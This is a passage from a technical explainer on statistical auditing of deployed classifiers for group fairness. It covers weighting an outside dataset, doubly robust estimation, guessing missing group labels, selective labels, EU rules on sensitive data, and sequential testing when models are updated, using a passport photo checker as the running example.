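
The benefit of such designs varies. Fogliato and colleagues grouped images by how likely a classifier was to have labelled them correctly, then sampled from each group. This cut the number of labels needed for a given precision to about a tenth on one image collection and a fifth on another, but saved no labels on a third collection. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) reports that the gains from using automatic scores to allocate human labels depend on the cases and the scoring model. On one dataset of human preferences, the mean squared error fell by only 3% with one model and 7% with another.

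### Weighting an outside dataset

Without access to the logs, an auditor still needs some information about the deployed system's cases. A simple check is to compare the make-up of the audit set with that of the deployment population. *DSAP* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) does this for face pictures that have no demographic labels. A separate model estimates each person's age, sex and race. An overlap index then adds up the smaller of each group's shares in the two collections, so it is 1 when the make-ups are identical and 0 when the collections have no group in common.

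The index can be computed for any characteristic. If 10% of group A's photographs are poor in the audit set and 40% are poor in deployment, the overlap is 10% + 60%, or 0.7. The overlap equals one minus the total variation distance in the theorem about auditing with another state's data. High demographic overlap is not enough, since two sets of people with the same ages and skin tones can still differ in photograph quality.

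If the mixes differ, the auditor can weight the audit cases to match the deployment population. Let a(k) be the share of a group's truly negative cases that are of kind k in the audit set, and d(k) the share in deployment. The group's false positive rate in deployment is

Σₖ d(k) × rate(k) = Σₖ a(k) × [d(k) / a(k)] × rate(k).

The right-hand side is an average over the audit set in which each case counts d(k) / a(k) times, a ratio called the importance weight. For continuous inputs, the weight is the input's density in deployment divided by its density in the audit set.

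In the original photo example, the checker flags 5% of clear photographs and 20% of poor ones in both groups. Suppose the audit set contains 1,000 acceptable photographs from each group, with 10% poor photographs in A and 50% in B (the first row of that table), while the deployed system receives 40% poor photographs in A and 20% in B (the last row).

| Photographs | Share in audit set | Share in deployment | Weight | Wrongly flagged in audit set | Wrongly flagged after weighting |
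|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | 45 of 900 | 30 |
| A, poor | 10% | 40% | 4 | 20 of 100 | 80 |
| B, clear | 50% | 80% | 1.6 | 25 of 500 | 40 |
| B, poor | 50% | 20% | 0.4 | 100 of 500 | 40 |

The weighted false positive rate is 11% in A and 8% in B, so B's rate is 3 percentage points lower. Without weighting, B's measured rate would have been 6 points higher than A's.

With these weights, each group keeps its own deployment mix, because the aim is to estimate the deployment gap. The weights in Pfohl and colleagues' statistic T_a have a different purpose, which is to make the population resemble one group.

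### The loss of precision

Weighting makes the result depend more heavily on fewer cases. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight of case i. For group A, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,000, so the effective sample size is 500. For B, the squares add up to 1,360, and the effective sample size is about 735.

The measure is only a guide because it ignores how much the outcome varies among the heavily weighted cases. In A, those are the poor photographs, whose results are hardest to predict, so the standard error is about 1.7 points instead of the 1.4 that a sample of 500 would imply. The interval for the gap runs from about −6.7 to 0.7 points. A direct sample of the same size from the logs would have given −5.6 to −0.4, which excludes zero.

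The loss would be far greater if only 1% of A's audit photographs were poor. Each poor photograph would have a weight of 40, so 10 photographs would determine most of the result, and the effective sample size would be about 61.

### Estimating the weights

Real cases differ in many characteristics at once, which makes densities hard to estimate. *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022) uses an easier method, which combines the two datasets and trains a model to predict which one each case came from. If the model gives a case a probability p of coming from the audit set, the case's weight is proportional to (1 − p) / p. The auditor needs the inputs of some deployed cases, but not their labels.

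These weights are calculated for all of a group's cases, but the false positive rate uses only cases whose true label is negative. Under covariate shift, the auditor can still use the same weights. The auditor weights every labelled case, drops those whose true label is positive, and divides the weighted number of false positives by the weighted number of remaining cases.

An operator that refuses to release individual records might still release averages, such as the share of poor photographs in each group. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) presents a method that weights the outside dataset so that its averages match the released ones, with confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in the released averages. These averages are enough in the photo example, because the share of poor photographs fully describes each group's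 mix.

### When weighting fails

Weighting cannot represent a kind of case that the audit set lacks. Suppose 10% of each group's deployed photographs are scans of old prints, and the audit set has none. Weighting gives flag rates of 11% for A and 8% for B on the other 90%. If the checker flagged none of the scans, A's overall rate would be 9.9%, and if it flagged all of them, 19.9%. For B, the limits are 7.2% and 17.2%. A's rate could therefore be anywhere from 7.3 points below B's to 12.7 points above it, and only testing some scans can narrow that range.

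Weighting also fails if the relation between input and label has changed. If the passport office begins to accept photos with faint shadows, some rejections that used to be correct become false positives. An audit set labeled before the change gives the wrong false positive rate under any weights.

A similar error arises when the recorded characteristics are too crude. "Poor" might mean slightly blurred in the audit set but badly underexposed in deployment. If the checker flagged 40% of the deployed poor photographs instead of 20%, A's true rate would be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40% = 19%, while the weighted estimate would still be 11%. The weights would look reasonable, so the auditor would have no warning. Labelling even a small sample of deployed cases would help reveal the problem.

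### The doubly robust estimator

An auditor can also estimate the deployment rate without weights, by training a model to predict how often the system errs on each kind of case and averaging its predictions over the deployed cases. This goes wrong if the predictions are wrong, just as weighting goes wrong if the weights are. Morrison and colleagues combine the two:

estimate = (1/n_D) Σ h(xⱼ) + (1/n_A) Σ w(xᵢ) × [ eᵢ − h(xᵢ) ].

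The first sum covers the n_D deployed cases, where h(x) is the predicted error rate for a case with inputs x. The second covers the n_A labelled audit cases, where eᵢ is 1 if the system made an error and 0 if it didn't. The second sum adds a weighted correction for the difference between the actual errors and the predictions.

This estimator is called doubly robust because, in large samples, it gives the right answer if either the predictions or the weights are right. The table shows its results for group A, whose true rate is 11%. The wrong error model predicts that the checker flags 10% of poor photographs instead of 20%. The wrong weights all equal 1.

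| Error model | Weights | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 11% | 0 | 11% |
| Wrong | Right | 7% | +4 points | 11% |
| Right | Wrong | 11% | 0 | 11% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 7% | +1 point | 8% |

Morrison and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 simulations. Using the original data without adjustment underestimated the error by 12%. The doubly robust estimator was unbiased only when at least one of its two models was right. With flexible models that could learn curved relationships, its bias was about 1%.

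They also applied it to a model that predicts lung cancer, using 25,825 participants in a screening trial and a survey of 189 people who represented everyone eligible for screening in the United States. Trial participants were better educated and less ethnically diverse than the eligible population. All three adjusted methods estimated a larger prediction error than the trial data alone. Weighting had a standard error 12% larger than the doubly robust estimator's. The doubly robust estimator protects against a wrong model, but it was less precise than the method based only on predicted errors. The survey didn't record who later developed cancer, so the researchers couldn't check which estimate was closest to the true error.

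Morrison and colleagues' formula gives an average error over everyone in a population. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) gives a version for specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. An auditor can apply this version to each group and subtract the results to get the gap in false positive rates.

The same combination also works within a log. Fogliato and colleagues' difference estimator predicts the result for every logged case, then corrects the average using the labelled cases, each weighted by 1/πᵢ, where πᵢ is its probability of being sampled. The auditor chose these probabilities and knows them exactly, so bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. This is a good reason to sample the logs rather than analyse outside data, however carefully.

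Double robustness does not protect against error when the audit data lack a kind of case or when the relation between input and label has changed. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, tested this with an estimator that also handles audit data in which only selected cases have labels. For example, a hospital knows a blood test result only for patients whose doctors ordered the test. The estimator gives more weight to labelled patients who resemble the unlabelled ones and to those who resemble patients at the new hospital where the classifier is deployed.

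In tests using intensive care records from several American hospitals and simulated outcomes, an estimator that corrected for both different patients and missing labels had the least bias at the three hospitals whose patients differed from the original hospital's. Correcting for only one of these problems could give a misleading result. But every method became increasingly biased when an unrecorded factor affected both the outcome and the chance of having a label, or when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. Removing labels from one extreme region of the simulated data did not bias the estimator, presumably because its predictions still held there, which an auditor can't count on with real cases.

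### Fairness estimates from a biased set of labels

The weights described so far assume covariate shift, which is often unrealistic. *Are Your Fairness Metrics Accurate?* (De Paolis Kaluza, Tholeti and colleagues, KDD 2025) makes a looser assumption, that the positives consist of several overlapping clusters and the negatives of several others. Each cluster has the same distribution of inputs in the labelled data and the deployment population, but the proportions of the clusters may differ between the two datasets and between groups. This allows both the overall distribution of inputs and the relation between input and label to change.

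The method needs a biased set of labelled cases and an unbiased set of unlabelled ones. An algorithm fits bell-shaped clusters to both sets together and estimates how common each cluster is. For a group's true positive rate, each labelled positive then receives the weight

density among the group's positives in deployment / density among its positives in the labelled data.

The false positive rate uses the same ratio for negatives. A second version replaces the denominator with the density among labelled positives from all groups, so it can use every labelled case and doesn't need group membership to be recorded in the labelled data.

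De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues tested both versions of the correction on simulated datasets of 25,000 cases, measuring gaps in true positive rates, false positive rates and precision. The uncorrected gaps were off by 25 to 40 percentage points on average where selection had distorted the labelled data most. This error came from which cases had labels, so more data would not have reduced it. With either correction, the error grew only slightly as selection became stronger. The version that used all groups' cases was generally more accurate, especially when one group had few labels.

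The simulations favoured the method because the data consisted of bell-shaped clusters, as the method assumes, and the researchers gave the algorithm the correct number of clusters. Borrowing cases from other groups also requires the inputs to capture everything that affects the classifier's output. Suppose the auditor records only photo quality, and the checker flags 30% of B's poor photographs but 20% of A's. Weighting A's photographs to match B's deployment mix, in which 20% are poor, would give an estimated false positive rate of 8% for B, when the true rate is 10%.

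The researchers also examined MutPred2, a program that predicts whether a small genetic change causes disease. The labelled changes came from ClinVar, a database of findings in patients that often omits ancestry. The unlabelled set had 851,704 changes from the general population, each seen in only one ancestry group. The estimated gaps between Europeans and four other groups were all below 2.1 percentage points. At one threshold, the true positive rate was 56.6% for changes seen in Europeans and 55.5% for those seen in people of African ancestry.

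De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues concluded that there was minimal evidence of unfairness, although 15 of their 36 comparisons were statistically significant. The true labels of the unlabelled changes are unknown, so the accuracy of the estimates depends on the assumption about clusters. The estimates also exclude changes that occur in more than one ancestry group, about 42% of those with ancestry information.

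### Explaining a difference between two audits

Two audits of the same service may disagree because the mix of cases changed, because the system now makes different errors on similar cases, or both. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky separate these causes by comparing errors on a mix of cases that both datasets share. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of a kind of case in the first and second dataset, its share of the shared mix is proportional to

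p(x) × q(x) / [ p(x) + q(x) ].

This is large only for cases that are common in both. The change in the error rate then has three parts:

- the change from the first audit's mix to the shared mix, with the first audit's errors;
- the change from the first audit's errors to the second's, on the shared mix;
- the change from the shared mix to the second audit's mix, with the second audit's errors.

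Suppose 50% of group B's photographs were poor in the first audit of the photo checker and 20% were poor in the second. The rate of wrong flags on B's poor photographs rose from 20% to 30% between the audits, while the rate on clear ones stayed at 5%. The formula gives a shared mix with 31.7% poor photographs.

| B's photographs | Errors | False positive rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audit, 50% poor | First audit | 12.50% | |
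| Shared mix, 31.7% poor | First audit | 9.76% | −2.74 points |
| Shared mix, 31.7% poor | Second audit | 12.93% | +3.17 points |
| Second audit, 20% poor | Second audit | 10.00% | −2.93 points |

B's overall rate fell by 2.5 points even though the checker had become worse for B. A's share of poor photographs rose from 10% to 40%, which raised A's overall rate from 6.5% to 11% even though its error rate at each level of photo quality stayed the same. The gap therefore went from 6 points to −1. Changes in the mix of photographs account for about −10.2 points of that change, and the new errors for +3.2. Anyone comparing the two published gaps would have seen what looked like a great improvement for B.

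The size of the middle part depends on the shared mix. It would be 5 points with the first audit's photographs and 2 points with the second's. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky report that other reasonable definitions of the shared mix led to much the same conclusions in their experiments. If the two datasets have no kinds of case in common, the method can't be used.

An employment model trained on data from West Virginia, without information on education, was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. The model made more errors on similar people in Maryland, which accounted for 6.3 points of the drop, with a standard error of about 1 point. The two changes in the mix of people together accounted for only 2.1 points. Adding education to the inputs and retraining on West Virginia's data raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, a model trained only on people aged 25 or under did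 much worse on the general population. Nearly all of that drop, 17.2 points, came from kinds of people who were rare or absent in the training data, so the remedy was to collect data on older people.

The middle part could reflect a software update that altered the errors on similar cases, but it could also reflect stricter labellers or an unrecorded difference between the photographs. Running the old version on the second audit's cases would isolate the effect of the update. Having the same labellers judge a mixture of old and new photographs, without dates, would show whether the labelling standard had changed.

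## Missing group labels, missing outcomes and change over time

Even a representative sample from a system's logs may not be enough to measure a gap between groups. The records may omit each person's group, or the true outcome may be known for only some cases. A result that was correct when the auditor drew the sample can also become outdated when the model or the population changes.

### Guessing group membership from names and addresses

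*Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) lists several reasons why companies don't record race or other sensitive characteristics: some laws forbid it, privacy standards discourage it, and companies fear bad publicity. An auditor may then have to guess these characteristics. The US consumer finance regulator did this for car loans, using census data to estimate the probability of each race from a customer's surname and address. Its estimates supported a $98 million fine against one lender, but later research found that the method tended to exaggerate disparities.

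Chen, Kallus and colleagues explain why in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018). Suppose the north of a town has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the south has 30 from A and 70 from B. An auditor who knows only the addresses counts everybody in the north as A and everybody in the south as B. The table gives the share of loan applications that a bank approves, and the gap (A's approval rate minus B's) in percentage points. The first two rows are examples from the paper.

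| Approval depends on | North, A / B | South, A / B | True gap | Gap from guesses | Gap from weighted guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address only | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Address, with some preference for B | 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Group only | 80% / 40% | 80% / 40% | 40 | 16 | 6 |
| Group, with some preference for the south | 50% / 30% | 70% / 50% | 12 | −12 | −5 |

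In the first row, the guess puts B's successful applicants in A and A's unsuccessful ones in B, which widens the gap. In the third row, address has no effect on approval, so the wrong guesses only mix the two groups and shrink the gap. In the last row, the gap reverses because the bank favours A over B but also favours the part of town where most of B lives.

The last column uses a method that Chen, Kallus and colleagues propose. Instead of assigning each person to one group, the auditor counts a northerner as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 in B. From their theorem, the error of this estimate for two groups is

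weighted gap − true gap = − average of [ π(z) × (1 − π(z)) × d(z) ] / (share of A × share of B),

where π(z) is the share of A at address z, d(z) is the gap between A and B at that address, and the average is over all applicants. The estimate is right when the bank treats neighbours from the two groups alike, as in the first row. If it favours A among neighbours, the estimate is too low.

A classifier's decisions meet this condition automatically if the auditor estimates each person's probability of group membership from all the inputs that the classifier uses. Two people with the same inputs then get the same decision, so d is zero. This works only for gaps in decisions, not for gaps in error rates, and the auditor's probabilities have to be accurate for the people in the logs.

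Chen, Kallus and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded applicants' self-reported race. They guessed race from the racial make-up of each census tract. Assigning people to groups overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while the weighted method understated them. The true value can also fall outside the two estimates. Both are too high in the second row of the table and too low in the third.

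Counting only people whose group is nearly certain does not reliably help either. Raising the required probability from 50% to 90% increased the share of the mortgage applicants left out from 6.5% to 63% and made the overestimate larger.

### Which mistakes the guesser makes

When group labels are missing, guessing them more accurately does not necessarily give a more accurate estimate of the gap between groups. In *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) trained seven programs to guess people's sex in the UCI Adult census data, then used the guesses to measure the gap in an income classifier's true positive rates between men and women. The true gap was 11.5 points. The least accurate program guessed sex correctly for 82.7% of people and gave an estimate of 12.0 points, while another that was correct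 for 83.8% gave an estimate of 20.5 points.

To see how the mistakes affect the result, Awasthi and colleagues assume that among truly positive people in the same group, a wrong guess is unrelated to the classifier's decision. Let g₀ and g₁ be the shares of groups 0 and 1 that the guesser gets wrong, among truly positive people. If the groups are the same size, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by

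γ = |1 − g₀ − g₁| / [ 1 − (g₀ − g₁)² ].

If the guesser is wrong about 20% of each group, γ is 0.6, and a true gap of 10 points appears as 6. If it makes the same number of mistakes but all of them are in group 1 (error rates of 0% and 40%), γ is 0.71, and the gap appears as 7.1. When the mistakes are evenly spread, 20% of the people in each guessed group belong to the other group. When they are all in group 1, everyone in guessed group 1 belongs there, and 29% of the people in the other guessed group don't. The misplaced shares of the two guessed groups then add up to 29% instead of 40%, so the gap shrinks less. Awasthi and colleagues prove that for groups of equal size, the most uneven spread of mistakes always preserves the most of the gap.

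This result depends on the assumption about unrelated mistakes, under which the measured gap can't be larger than the true one. Six of the seven guessers in the census test overstated the gap, so the assumption clearly failed there. Awasthi and colleagues also construct a case in which the classifier has no gap, but the best possible guesser produces a measured gap of 100 points. The guesser relies on the same feature as the classifier, so it puts everyone the classifier selects in one group and everyone else in the other.

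An auditor who can ask a small number of people for their true group can estimate g₀ and g₁ and divide the measured gap by γ. Awasthi and colleagues tried this on 2,883 English and German footballers in data from a video game, guessing nationality from names. The classifier predicted high wages from age and playing ability. The uncorrected gap was off by 8.3 points on average. Correcting it with 100 known nationalities reduced the error to 5.4 points, while a gap calculated from those 100 players alone was off by 8.4. But on the census data, the correction made the estimate worse. The auditor still needs some known cases, because without them the same records can be consistent with both no gap and an enormous one.

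### Estimating a group's share without classifying its members

An auditor can compare groups' approval rates using group B's share of the approved applicants and its share of the rejected ones, without knowing which applicants belong to B. Estimating such shares is called quantification.

A simple version corrects a count of guesses for the guesser's known error rates. If a guesser labels a share c of some set of people as B, B's true share is

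(c − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate),

where both rates describe the guesser, not the classifier under audit. Suppose it correctly labels 80% of B and wrongly labels 10% of A. A bank approves 500 applicants and rejects 500, and the guesser labels 31% of the approved and 59% of the rejected as B. The formula gives true shares of (0.31 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 30% and (0.59 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 70%. B therefore has 150 approvals among 500 applicants and A has 350 among 500, a gap of 40 points. The uncorrected guesses would have given a gap of 28.

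This version still guesses each person's group, although the auditor can discard the guesses after counting them. Another method, HDy, estimates B's share without assigning anyone to a group. It takes the distributions of the guesser's scores among known members of A and known members of B, then finds the mixture of the two that best matches the scores of the approved applicants. B's share of that mixture is the estimate.

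Fabris and colleagues recommend building one estimator for approved people and another for rejected people. Both need a small set of people whose group is known, for example from a voluntary survey. Across five kinds of test that changed the data in different ways, several quantification methods estimated the gap in approval rates more accurately than either method Chen, Kallus and colleagues studied. Fabris and colleagues also found two methods that measured the gap precisely but were poor at identifying individuals, which limits the harm from misuse.

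The correction assumes that members of B who answered the survey resemble members of B in the logs, at least within the approved and rejected sets. If mainly younger members answer, the guesser's error rates will be wrong for the rest. A weak guesser also magnifies sampling error, because the formula then divides by a small number.

### European rules on collecting sensitive data to test for bias

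Asking people directly avoids these problems, and European law now allows it in more cases. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. Its new Article 4a lets companies and public bodies process "special categories" of personal data to detect and correct bias. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, but not sex or age, which fall under the ordinary data protection rules.

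The earlier provision covered only providers (roughly, developers) of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers organisations that use those systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems. The processing must be "strictly necessary". Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the legislators rejected a looser test proposed by the European Commission.

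Several conditions affect how an audit can work:

- The organisation has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- No other party may receive or access the sensitive data.
- The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

The ban on access by others makes it hard to hand records to an outside auditor. An arrangement like the one in Amsterdam, where journalists sent code and received only totals, may be more compatible with the ban. The deletion rule could also make it necessary to collect the labels again for a later audit.

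For most systems, Article 4a permits bias testing but does not require it. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and correct any they find, starting on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment tools, and on 2 August 2028 for those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

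### Outcomes known for only some cases

The X-ray audits had a label for every patient, though some labels were wrong. In other settings, many cases have no label. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a welfare office learns whether an application was sound only if someone investigates it. This is called the selective-labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines whose true outcome anyone observes. It often affects audits of deployed systems because the system's output is part of that decision.

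The error measures an auditor can calculate depend on whether outcomes are known for the people the system flagged or for those it did not. In the welfare example, investigators check the applications that the system flags. A bank refuses loans to people its system flags as likely defaulters, so it learns outcomes only for the people the system did not flag.

| Measure | Outcomes for flagged cases only | Outcomes for unflagged cases only |
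|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | Yes | No |
| False positive share | Yes | No |
| Missed positives as a share of unflagged cases | No | Yes |
| False positive rate | No | No |
| True positive rate | No | No |

Suppose a welfare office has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, A and B. Its system flags 100 from A and 200 from B, and investigators find that half the flags in each group are wrong. The false discovery rate is 50% for both groups, but the false positive share, measured against all applicants in the group, is 5% for A and 10% for B. To calculate the false positive and false negative rates, the auditor has to find out or assume how many of the 900 unflagged applications from A and the 800 from B needed investigating. The table shows the results in percent.

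| Treatment of unflagged applications | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | True positive rate, A | True positive rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume none needed investigating | 5.3 | 11.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Assume at most 10% did | 5.3 to 5.8 | 11.1 to 12.2 | 36 to 100 | 56 to 100 |
| Use a model that predicts 5% in both groups | 5.5 | 11.6 | 53 | 71 |
| Check 200 from each at random and find 4 in A, 12 in B | 5.4 | 11.7 | 74 | 68 |

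The false positive rates hardly depend on the method, because most applications are sound and a few undetected problems barely change the number of truly negative cases. If the 10% limit is credible, the auditor can therefore report a gap of about 5 to 7 points in these rates without checking any unflagged applications. Such bounds reflect the auditor's uncertainty and take little work to produce, but for the true positive rate they are too wide to show which group the system serves better.

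A model can fill in the missing outcomes, but in the table it gets the direction of the gap in true positive rates wrong. It was trained on flagged applications, and unflagged ones may differ in ways that nobody recorded. The same problem biased Ulichney and Coston's estimator. If the system flags everything above a fixed score and investigators check nothing else, the model has no examples from below that score. It has to extrapolate, and the labelled data can't be used to test whether it does so correctly.

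Random checks avoid both problems because they cover the unflagged applications, but they need large samples when positives are rare. The checks found only 4 problems in A and 12 in B, so the 95% intervals for the true positive rates run from about 52% to 91% in A and from 55% to 80% in B, and the audit doesn't show which group has the higher rate. More checks would narrow the intervals, and a model could help choose which cases to check more often.

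The checks also burden the people involved. A welfare office can sometimes examine a file without delaying payment, but a bank has to make the loan to learn whether an applicant it would have rejected will repay. Random checks of applications that neither staff nor software had flagged would have filled the same gap in Amsterdam's records. If nobody will fund such checks, the auditor should report the measures that the known outcomes support and give bounds for the rest.

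### Why repeated tests give false alarms

A deployed system needs more than one audit, but repeating an ordinary significance test raises the chance of a false alarm. When no gap exists, a test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of reporting one. A regulator that runs this test on fresh data each month therefore has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing all the data so far after each new batch gives fewer false alarms, because successive tests share most of their cases. Ten evenly spaced tests still give about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, and a regulator that keeps testing forever will eventually get one.

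Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that an auditor can check after every case and stop at any time. The auditor plays an imaginary game, betting that the system treats the groups differently. For false positives in the passport photo checker, it works as follows:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Before seeing the next cases, choose a stake λ. A positive stake is a bet that the checker wrongly flags B more often than A.
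3. Take one acceptable photograph from each group. Let g be 1 if the checker flags only B's, −1 if it flags only A's, and 0 otherwise.
4. Multiply the wealth by 1 + λg.
5. If the wealth reaches 20, stop and report a gap. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Four rounds might go like this:

| Round | Stake | Wrongly flagged | Wealth multiplied by | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | B only | 1.2 | 1.20 |
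| 2 | 0.2 | Neither | 1.0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.3 | A only | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.2 | B only | 1.2 | 1.01 |

If the checker's false positive rates are equal, a flag for B alone is as likely as a flag for A alone. The expected multiplier is then 1 whatever the stake, so no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the auditor looks. For a significance level α other than 5%, the target is 1/α.

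If there is a gap, a good sequence of stakes makes the wealth grow exponentially. Chugg and colleagues choose stakes with an algorithm that learns from earlier rounds and never risks more than half the wealth. Suppose the false positive rates are 6.5% for A and 12.5% for B, as in the first example of the photo checker. An auditor who knew the best stake, about 0.35, would reach a wealth of 20 after roughly 280 rounds on average. An auditor who has to learn it would need longer. An ordinary test with an 80% chance of detecting this gap needs about 370 acceptable photographs per group, and with that test the auditor can't stop early or add more photographs afterwards.

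If the budget runs out first, Chugg and colleagues allow the auditor to draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and report a gap if the wealth is at least U/α. With a wealth of 8 at the 5% level, the auditor has a 40% chance of reporting a gap. This step is statistically valid, but two auditors with identical data could publish opposite conclusions, which would be hard to defend in a dispute. A public audit would do better to report the wealth and describe the result as inconclusive.

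If it runs long enough, the basic test also detects even a difference too small to matter, so Chugg and colleagues give a version that tests whether the gap exceeds a chosen tolerance. They also give versions that allow for changes in how the auditor samples cases, in the model or in the population. They tried the method on credit, census and insurance data, including a case where the model was retrained during the audit. When rates change over time, an alarm is evidence that the groups' rates differed at some point, not that they differ today. The auditor still needs a recent sample to estimate the present gap.

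*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) extends the approach to several streams of data, such as the same system at several hospitals, with a separate wealth for each. Testing each stream separately at the 5% level would bring back the problem of multiple false alarms. One solution is to average the wealths, because the average also has only a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 if every stream is fair.

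### Auditing a model that its owner will replace

An audit describes the version of the model that the auditor tested. If the owner can replace that version with any other model, the audit result puts no limit on the new model's gap between groups. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, ask what an auditor can guarantee if the owner first announces a set of possible replacements. They focus on the difference between groups in the share of people who receive a positive decision.

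In "weak auditing", the auditor estimates the present model's gap and finds one replacement in the set whose gap is as close to it as possible. In "strong auditing", the auditor must find every replacement that keeps the gap the same. An earlier approach by other researchers required the new model to agree with the old one on the audited cases, which ruled out almost any real change.

For a finite set of |F| possible models, Ajarra and Basu prove that weak auditing is possible with a number of cases of the order of

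(18 / ε²) × log( 8|F| / δ ),

where ε is the permitted error in the gap and δ the permitted chance of failure. For 1,000 models, an error of 5 points and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 86,000 cases. Doubling the number of models adds only about 5,000, but halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the total.

For infinite sets of models, such as all straight lines that could divide applicants on a graph, the number of cases depends on how many different gaps the models can produce. Take three people, two from one group and one from the other. A straight line can select them in eight ways, but these give only five different gaps, because selecting either of the two people from the same group has the same effect, and selecting everyone gives the same gap as selecting no one. Ajarra and Basu turn this count into a measure called the SP dimension, and prove that weak auditing is possible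 if and only if it is finite. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, the standard measure of how many patterns a set of models can fit. If the VC dimension is infinite, neither weak nor strong auditing is possible, so an owner who reserves the right to switch to a model of unlimited flexibility can't get a guarantee in advance.

Ajarra and Basu tested their method on a criminal justice dataset and a dataset of students' results, replacing a simple model with a neural network or a random forest. In their results table, the error in the estimated gap with 1,000 labelled cases is 2.3 points on the first dataset and 0.8 on the second, but in the text they report errors consistently below 0.5 points.

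The guarantee needs more test cases because it has to hold for every candidate model. Once the owner has chosen a replacement, about 770 cases from each group are enough to measure its gap to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Testing the chosen model is a better use of an auditor's time unless the owner needs approval before choosing.

A new version of the checker can have the same gap as the old one on current photographs but a different gap once the share of poor photographs changes. Suppose 10% of each group's photographs are poor, and the old checker flags 5% of clear photographs and 20% of poor ones in both groups, or 6.5% overall. The new version treats A the same way, but flags 30% of B's poor photographs and 3.9% of its clear ones, which is also 6.5% overall. Both versions have a gap of zero. If the share of poor photographs rises to 50% in both groups, the old version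 still has no gap, but the new one has a gap of more than 4 points.

### What an old audit is still worth

Without knowing the true outcomes, an auditor can find the most that an update could have changed the gap in selection rates by running both versions on the same recent cases and counting the decisions that differ. If the versions disagree on 1% of A's cases and 2% of B's, the gap can't have moved by more than 3 points on those cases. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) uses the betting method to monitor for such changes in language models, where a simple count of changed decisions is less informative because each version can word its answers differently.

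The old labelled cases are useful for measuring error rates if they still resemble the cases the system receives and the labelling standard hasn't changed. Selective labels make them less useful. Suppose investigators checked the 100 applications that the old version flagged, and the new version flags 70 of those and 30 others. Nobody knows whether the 30 new flags are right. If the auditor drops them, the new version's false discovery rate will describe only the cases that both versions flagged, so investigators need to check at least a random sample of the new flags before anyone compares the versions.
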